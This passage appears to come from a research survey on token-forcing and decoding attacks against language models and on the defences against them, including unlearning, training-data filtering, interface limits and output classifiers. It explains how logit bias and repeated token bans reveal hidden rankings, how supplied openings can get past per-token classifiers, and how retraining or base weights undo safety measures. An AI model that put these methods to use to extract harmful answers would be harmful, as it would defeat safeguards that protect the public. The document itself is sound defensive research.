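| Plain opening | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| FLIP | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Weak-to-strong | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| LINT | 2.25 | 0.77 |
| JULI, interface access | 2.21 | 0.75 |
| JULI, full access | 3.44 | 2.35 |
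| Emulated disalignment | 3.02 | 3.36 |

LINT and the interface version of JULI each lost about two thirds of their Info Scores and ended up only slightly above the score for no attack. This is the strongest result against LINT for any of the defences discussed here. The reward model, however, scores LINT's answers higher on the defended model than on the ordinary one. But its scores agreed poorly with human judgements in the same paper, so the Info Score is the better guide.

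Against the defended model, JULI with full access kept about two thirds of its score. Its score fell by 45% on MaliciousInstruct but only from 2.45 to 2.04 on the 26 hardest AdvBench requests. Since the add-on network can't write a coherent harmful answer alone, the defended model's token ranking must still contain a good deal of usable harmful content.

Emulated disalignment avoids the defence because it builds its answer from the base model's predictions, so damaging the defended model's ability to write harmful text doesn't damage the answer. Wang and colleagues say attackers often can't get an unaligned base version. That is true of most closed models, but the attack on Llama-3-8B used the base version Meta had published.

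### Unlearning

The defences so far leave most of the model's harmful knowledge in place. Unlearning tries to remove it from a trained model. Most methods use an objective of this form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\ell_f] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\ell_r]$$

The first loss falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the material it should forget, and the second falls as it gets better at the material it should keep. Researchers usually check the result with greedy decoding, which can miss remaining knowledge just as it misses a harmful answer ranked below a refusal.

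Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, instead measure what comes out when someone asks the same question k times:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

S_j is a score between 0 and 1 for how much answer j reveals. If every score is either 0 or 1, leak@k is the chance that at least one of k answers reveals the fact. A fact that appears in 1% of answers has a leak@1 of 0.01 and a leak@128 of 0.72.

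To get a stable estimate, the researchers sample more answers than they need. If c of n sampled answers reveal the fact, the chance that a random group of k contains at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two revealing answers among 200, for example, the estimate for k = 10 is 9.8%.

One of their tests used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The original model had learned the answers, and several methods then tried to remove them. A "retrained" model had never seen the material to be forgotten. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B at temperature 1 without a top-p limit:

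| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the material | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a common method that makes the unwanted answers less likely. Its leak@128 of 0.745 overstates how much knowledge remained, because the retrained model scored 0.622 with none of that knowledge. With 128 tries, a model often guesses right, especially when a question has few plausible answers. A better measure is how much of the gap between the original and retrained models NPO closed, which was 69% with one sample and 53% with 128. Repeated sampling therefore revealed knowledge that a single sample tended to miss.

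Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that once a sample contains the first sensitive token, the model often becomes very confident of the next ones. Unlearning, like refusal, can therefore be shallow, changing the first token to hide an answer that the model could still complete. An attacker who can force that token wouldn't need many samples to recover the answer.

In most of the tests, top-p had more effect than temperature. With a top-p threshold of 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more samples, even at temperature 1, because the decoder excluded the less likely tokens. A hosted service can impose such a limit, but someone who runs the model privately can remove it.

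RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model during training and adds the revealing ones to the material to be forgotten. It reduced leak@128 to 0.041, and of all the models tested, the one trained with RULE scored best on the material it should keep. But a model that had never seen the facts would guess them far more often, so RULE has evidently trained the model to avoid the right answers, which is different from removing the knowledge. The researchers also let the model answer the benchmark's own questions freely, so their results don't show whether forced tokens would bring the answers back.

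The same paper tested hazardous biology with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark. A model trained with RMU, which unlearns by changing internal states, revealed almost nothing under cautious sampling but clearly leaked at temperature 1 without a top-p limit. The model trained with NPO did not leak, but only because it answered open questions in this field with gibberish.

An attacker with the weights can also retrain the model on the unlearned material. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned a tenth of a dataset and then trained on a random tenth of what they had unlearned. The test measured the shortest prefix that made the model reproduce the rest of an answer. Resistance to relearning depended heavily on the method. With the paper's version of NPO, the model stayed close to one trained only on the retained data, while with standard RMU it regained much of what it had unlearned.

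### Filtering the training data

Developers can also filter harmful documents out of the training data from the start, while still training the model to predict the next token. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a way to give open-weight models safeguards that are hard to remove by tampering. If the filter works, the weights contain no suppressed answer, so forcing tokens produces only guesses or made-up content.

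Moonshot used filtering in October 2026, before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a report based on Reuters, the company removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the environments it used for reinforcement learning. It wanted to make the model worse at finding and exploiting software flaws without weakening its general programming ability. On Moonshot's internal test of such attacks, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

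Moonshot reports that the filtered model is still better at such attacks than its predecessor. The reduction was probably modest because finding software flaws depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering should work better for specialist facts that a model can't derive from the rest of its training.

Filtering can make a model less capable of helping with harmful requests, but it doesn't make the model refuse them. FAR.AI's supplied opening still got past the refusals of Kimi K3.1 Pro almost every time, on requests that included cyberattacks. Filtering also affects legitimate users, since companies that check their own software for flaws need many of the same skills.

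### What an attacker with the weights can still do

Someone who downloads a model can use every attack on its decoding and can also change the model itself. The table lists the most direct remaining options:

| Defence | Where a forced answer should lead | Remaining options for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Deepened alignment | Back to refusal | Bar refusal tokens throughout, or correct every token |
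| Strategic deflection | To a related harmless answer | Search for a harmful alternative, which the tests didn't try |
| Circuit breakers | To incoherent text | Correct every token, with weaker results, or use the base version |
| Unlearning | To missing or wrong facts | Sample repeatedly, or retrain on some of the removed material |
| Data filtering | To missing or wrong facts | Supply the missing material in the prompt or through training |

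Further training threatens all of these defences because, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes, it can weaken any alignment that developers install before release. The paper measures the safety of a model's content separately from its tendency to refuse, because a defence can strengthen one and leave the other vulnerable. Content safety matters more for forced answers, since the attacker has already bypassed the refusal.

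Qi and colleagues found that models with deepened alignment were still vulnerable to training on harmful examples, though less so in several cases. They also designed a training objective that keeps the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests under the standard objective and 4.6% under theirs. A company that lets customers train its hosted models can impose this objective, but someone who has the weights can use the standard one instead.

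Publishing a base version undermines any defence that developers add only to the finished assistant, as they usually do with deepened alignment, deflection and circuit breakers. Filtering the data before pre-training protects the base version as well. To restore the missing knowledge, an attacker must first find the material, whereas training on 100 examples can remove a refusal if the model already has the knowledge.

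But removing knowledge does little against insults, scam messages and propaganda, which mostly require fluent writing. A developer can't remove that ability without ruining the model. Deflection and circuit breakers are better suited to these harms, though someone with the weights may be able to undo them.

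## Limiting what the interface returns and accepts

A company that keeps its weights private doesn't have to rely on training alone, because every request passes through software it controls. It can show users less of the ranking, refuse their attempts to choose tokens, limit repeated requests and check answers before sending them.

### Hidden scores and logit bias

Withholding log probabilities or shortening the top-k list makes attacks harder, but how much harder depends on the model. Limiting the list to five candidates nearly stopped LINT on Llama-2-70B but not on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. BlindBias needs no list if it can sample repeatedly and have the model continue from a supplied opening.

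Hiding the numbers achieves even less while the interface accepts a logit bias, a number that the user adds to the logits of chosen tokens. In the five-token example from the first section, a top-3 list shows A, B and C and hides D. If a user adds 10 to D's logit, D moves to the top with a log probability of −0.003, and A follows with −6.003. D is now 6 above A, so it was originally 4 below. In general,

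$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + b$$

Here b is the bias added to token i, R is a reference token (A in the example), z stands for the original logits, and y for the log probabilities that the interface returns with the bias applied. Carlini and colleagues used this method on OpenAI's models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently developed a very similar method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. With a top-5 list, each query reveals four tokens besides the reference, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries.

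The method still works when the interface returns only text, but it takes more queries. Under greedy decoding, the smallest bias that makes D the top choice equals the distance between D and A, and a user can find it by repeatedly halving the range. For example, if adding 20, 10 or 5 makes D the top choice but adding 2.5 doesn't, the distance lies between 2.5 and 5. Searching a range of B to a precision of ε takes about log₂(B/ε) queries. For a range of 40 and a precision of 0.01, that is log₂(4,000), or about 12.

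Carlini and colleagues measured the cost of several versions:

| What the interface returns | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 with log probabilities | Four tokens per query | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top token with its log probability | Bias limited to −1 or 0 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Text only | One token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Text only | Many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

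A bias of −1 takes a little probability away from D, which raises the top token A's probability from 82.9% to 83.7%. The size of that rise is enough to calculate D's original probability of 1.5%, even though D stays far from the top. Searching many tokens at once is efficient because each response shows that one biased token ranked above all the others.

Finlayson and colleagues estimate that a complete set of scores, or logits, takes 800,000 queries to obtain without log probabilities. Their figure matches a base-10 logarithm, but repeated halving requires base 2, which gives about 2.7 million. Either number looks prohibitive, but they also describe a shortcut. A model computes its 100,000 logits from a much smaller set of internal numbers, 4,096 in their example, by a fixed linear calculation. After collecting about 4,096 complete sets of logits, an attacker can work out any new set from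 only 4,096 of its values. With top-5 log probabilities, each new set then takes about 800 queries instead of at least 20,000. Collecting the initial sets takes many queries, but one person can do it and publish the result for everyone else.

Attackers who want a harmful answer rarely need such precision. LINT uses only the order of the tokens, which a user can find by banning tokens with a large negative bias. Under greedy decoding, the first query returns the top token, A. Banning A then returns B, banning A and B returns C, and banning all three returns D.

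### What OpenAI changed and what else a provider can do

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log probabilities it returned. In the example, a user who added 10 to D would still get D as the text, but the list would show A, B and C with their original log probabilities. This blocks the cheaper method, which reads D's log probability from the list, but the search that uses only the text still works. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the cost of that search, which their shortcut reduces.

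The two papers discuss several other controls:

| Control | What it stops | What remains, or what it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Every method known in 2024 for recovering full scores | Users lose a way to block unwanted words and steer the output |
| Allow users only to ban tokens | Precise recovery of scores | Repeated bans still reveal the order |
| Refuse logit bias and log probabilities in one request | The cheapest method | Text-only search, at about ten times the cost |
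| Add noise to the logits | Precise recovery, if there is enough noise | A less useful model |
| Limit biased queries for each prompt | Collecting many scores | The provider must track queries across accounts |

Both papers were about extracting details of the model itself, and a control that prevents this can fail against an attacker who only wants a ranking. The clearest example is the list of banned tokens, which Carlini and colleagues recommend because it would defeat their attack. It would still let a user move down the ranking one token at a time. They also warn that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might leak scores even without logit bias.

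Logit bias is less useful for forcing a whole answer, because it applies at every position. A bias large enough to force D at the first position also forces D at the second. The user therefore has to stop after one token and needs a way to make the model continue from it.

### Refusing supplied openings

Preventing users from supplying the start of a response for the model to continue stops LINT, JULI, BlindBias and ready-made openings, but repeated sampling and jailbreak prompts still work. This therefore seems to block more attacks than the other controls over what users can see or choose.

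A restriction on prefixes has to cover every other feature that has the same effect. A required output format can also force tokens, and an interface may let users edit the model's reasoning even if it blocks edits to the final answer. Filtering both the prompt and the format helps, but the grammar attacks showed that a request split between the two can still get through.

### What providers allowed in 2026

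According to OpenAI's undated API reference, support for settings differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for 20 alternatives worked on an April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 nano, a model that doesn't reason before answering. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error to expect from the GPT-5 series: log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". That post also mentions GPT-5.3, so it probably dates from 2026. According to a third-party summary, *openai chat completions*, OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject logit bias, among other settings. None of these pages covers the GPT-6 models of autumn 2026.

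Anthropic used to recommend prefix continuation, which it calls prefill. According to its current API reference, which is undated, some models continue from a supplied opening and others return an error. Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept prefill, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, a notice from the software vendor Agno dated April 2, 2026. Anthropic's *Release notes* from November 2026 indicate that requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 could still change the temperature, top-p and top-k settings.

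Anthropic has also restricted edits to a conversation's history. According to the company, a feature whose test version is dated August 2026 rejects or drops the model's earlier reasoning if a user has changed the messages before it. Anthropic says the feature is meant to hinder distillation, in which another developer trains a model on Claude's output. It should also make it harder to steer Claude by rewriting the earlier conversation.

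DeepSeek's interface is much more permissive, according to its *Chat Completions API* page, where the sample response has a timestamp from late October 2026. The interface returns up to 20 alternatives with log probabilities at each position, for both the answer and the reasoning. A test feature also lets users supply the opening of either. The page lists no logit bias option. If the decoder picks a token outside the top 20, the interface returns −9999 instead of the token's true log probability.

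**Moonshot.** Moonshot AI's *Partial Mode* describes prefix continuation for Kimi K3, which came out in mid-2026, so the page dates from then or later. The documentation for Genkit's *Kimi plugin*, a third-party tool, lists a log probability option for the same family. Moonshot AI fixes some generation settings and returns an error if a user tries to change them, according to its *models overview*, which covers Kimi K3.1 Pro and so dates from October 2026 or later.

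For Google, the most specific evidence comes from experiments. The JULI attack on Gemini 2.5 used top-5 log probabilities. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported results for BlindBias on Gemini 3.5 Flash. That attack needs an endpoint that continues a supplied opening and allows repeated sampling. These tests show what the endpoints accepted at the time, and they don't cover Gemini 4.

The evidence is uneven, but OpenAI and Anthropic had clearly withdrawn features that DeepSeek and Moonshot still offered. Moonshot also has less to gain from withdrawing them, because anyone can run its published weights without using its interface.

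### Limiting repeated queries

Limiting repeated requests hinders some attacks far more than others. BlindBias and JULI can need hundreds of calls per answer, but LINT needed only a few dozen on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, and supplying a ready-made opening for the answer takes one. A limit strict enough to stop LINT would also block much ordinary software.

A provider could instead look for suspicious patterns, such as many requests that share a prompt and differ only in how much of the answer they include. Carlini and colleagues describe problems with this kind of control in their own setting. The provider has to remember what each user has sent, and an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. To catch that, the provider has to pool records across users, which creates a privacy risk. Earlier detectors of malicious queries were also easy to evade.

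### Screening the output

An output classifier is a separate program that checks the model's text and blocks it if it looks harmful. Because it checks only the text, in principle it works equally well whether the model produced that text through prompting, forced tokens or chance in sampling.

The simplest output check waits for the complete answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sanitize Your Responses* that this conflicts with streaming, in which users see each token as soon as the model produces it. The provider must either delay the whole answer or risk showing harmful text before checking it. Fu and colleagues propose a small classifier that scores the model's internal states at every token. To avoid false alarms, it interrupts the answer only when the average score over the last few tokens passes a threshold.

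Averaging the scores delays the alarm slightly. Suppose the classifier averages over four tokens with a threshold of 0.5, and the score jumps from 0 to 0.9 when the text turns harmful. The averages are then 0.225, 0.45 and 0.675, so the alarm comes at the third harmful token. The provider can hold back a few tokens so that the harmful ones don't reach the user before the alarm. Fu and colleagues designed the system for leaks of private information and assume an attacker who can only write prompts.

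Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, check larger units. Their program looks for likely ends of statements, such as a full stop or a new line, and has a classifier judge the prompt together with the answer so far. If the classifier objects, the program deletes the latest statement and has the model write another. Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the accepted answers follow the distribution

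$$p_G(y) = \frac{p(y)\,G(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,G(y')}$$

Here p(y) is the model's original probability for answer y, and G(y) is 1 if the classifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. If a model refuses 60% of the time, gives a harmless answer 30% and a harmful one 10%, a perfect classifier changes these figures to 66.7%, 33.3% and 0%.

The paper also derives a high-probability upper limit on the remaining risk. But it defines risk by the classifier's output, so a harmful answer that the classifier wrongly accepts counts as safe. The limit also assumes that future requests resemble the ones used for calibration, and attackers have reason to send different ones.

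#### Supplied openings and displayed reasoning

Prefix continuation, in which a user supplies the start of an answer and the model continues it, can let harmful text past a classifier that checks only the new text. A user could build a harmful 100-token answer over 100 calls, supplying the answer so far and requesting one more token each time. The classifier would check only single tokens, such as "the", that look harmless on their own. It therefore has to check the request, the supplied opening and the new text together on every call.

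Deleting the latest statement doesn't help if the harmful part is in the opening, which the user wrote. C-SafeGen's proof assumes that everything after a harmful statement is harmful too. Under that assumption, no continuation is acceptable, so the provider should reject the request. This will sometimes block legitimate users, such as a moderator who wants a model to complete an analysis of an abusive message.

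Classifiers also have to cover any reasoning that users can see. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, found that some deployed models showed harmful content in their reasoning even when the final answer was redacted. The reasoning usually streams first, so users can see it before a check on the final answer begins.

DeepSeek's interface offers a stricter review of input and output, but the developer who sends the request decides whether to turn it on. The review can protect an honest developer's customers from harmful text, but a developer who wants that text can leave it off. Defending against these attacks therefore depends on the provider's compulsory checks.

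#### Measured results

The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Mrinank Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier for prompts and another for answers, using synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The answer classifier reassesses the answer at every token and can stop it partway through. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

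Fairoze and colleagues note that attacks using encoded text defeated the system despite more than 3,000 hours of adversarial testing. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each answer in the context of the whole conversation, because evaluating answers in isolation had left weaknesses. It runs lightweight checks first and more compute-intensive ones only when needed. Anthropic reports that this takes one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the new conversation-level classifier on everything, and that the new system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

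These figures are encouraging, but they mainly cover jailbreak prompts and a narrow set of very dangerous subjects. They don't measure how well the classifiers resist an attacker who forces tokens. Scam messages and propaganda are also harder to screen than weapons instructions, because they can look almost identical to legitimate writing.

### Changing the provider's own decoding

A provider can also use the decoder for defence. SafeDecoding, which Zhangchen Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs a second version of the model with extra training in refusal. For the first few tokens of an answer, it considers only tokens that both versions rank highly and adjusts their probabilities:

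$$p_i' = p_i + \alpha\,(q_i - p_i)$$

Here p_i is the original model's probability for token i, q_i is the second version's, and α sets the strength. Suppose a jailbreak prompt has raised the original model's probability for the answer token D to 45%, with the refusal token A at 40%, and the second version gives D 25% and A 60%. With α = 2, D falls to 5% and A rises to 80%.

This strengthens the part of the answer where safety training already has most of its effect. That may be enough against a jailbreak prompt, but LINT also forces tokens later in the answer. A supplied opening can also bypass the defence entirely if the software counts the first few tokens from the start of the answer. Counting from where the model takes over would fix that problem but wouldn't prevent the later interventions.

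*Any-Depth Alignment* suggests a decoding change that targets forced text more directly. The provider could periodically insert the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which brought back refusals in the paper's tests.

None of these defences filters the top-k list that a user sees. SafeDecoding comes closest because it compares two such lists, but only to choose the next token. If the interface reported the original model's ranking, D would still appear at 45%. A provider that combines SafeDecoding with visible log probabilities should therefore report the adjusted values.

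Removing only the dangerous alternatives would be difficult, because whether a token such as "I" or "The" is dangerous depends on what follows it. The provider would have to generate a sentence from each alternative to judge it, which for 20 alternatives and 20 tokens per sentence means 400 extra tokens at every position. Gaps in the filtered list might also show an attacker where dangerous alternatives had been removed.

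### Costs to legitimate users

People use log probabilities to see how confident a model is. For example, a company that sorts documents automatically can send the ones the model is unsure about to a person. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer asks whether OpenAI will restore log probabilities or whether anyone knows another way to score confidence.

Limiting the interface also makes outside scrutiny harder. Finlayson and colleagues show that complete token scores can reveal whether a provider has changed a model without telling its customers, and help distinguish a full retraining from a smaller change such as a new hidden prompt. They see this as a reason to keep the feature and conclude that its benefits outweigh the harm to providers. However, their assessment concerns trade secrets and accountability, and doesn't weigh the risk of harmful answers.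 Safety researchers also lose access, as the results on short lists in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* showed.

Prefix continuation is useful mainly for controlling the form and style of an answer. Moonshot AI's *use partial mode feature of kimi api* describes another use, completing an answer that the length limit cut off. Developers can do many of these jobs in other ways, such as with structured output or instructions in the system prompt, but removing prefix continuation still disrupts existing software. Agno reports that conversations ending with a partial answer caused silent failures or malformed requests when developers moved to Claude 4.6.

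For the most capable closed models, the case for preventing users from writing the start of a response looks stronger than the case for hiding log probabilities. Forcing a model to output chosen tokens turns a visible ranking into an answer, and most legitimate uses of forcing have substitutes. Confidence scores and audits that rely on log probabilities are harder to replace. A provider that blocked every form of forcing could probably return a short list of top-ranked tokens with little extra risk of harmful answers, although it might still withhold the list to prevent distillation. It could also give vetted researchers fuller access than it gives the public.

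### Why these controls don't bind users of open-weight models

All these controls are in the software around the model, so someone who downloads the weights can avoid them by using different software. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for serving models, announced preview support for Kimi K3 in July. That model has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, but an attacker can rent servers or look for another company that hosts it with fewer restrictions. Whoever operates the copy can read every logit, force any token and leave out the classifier.
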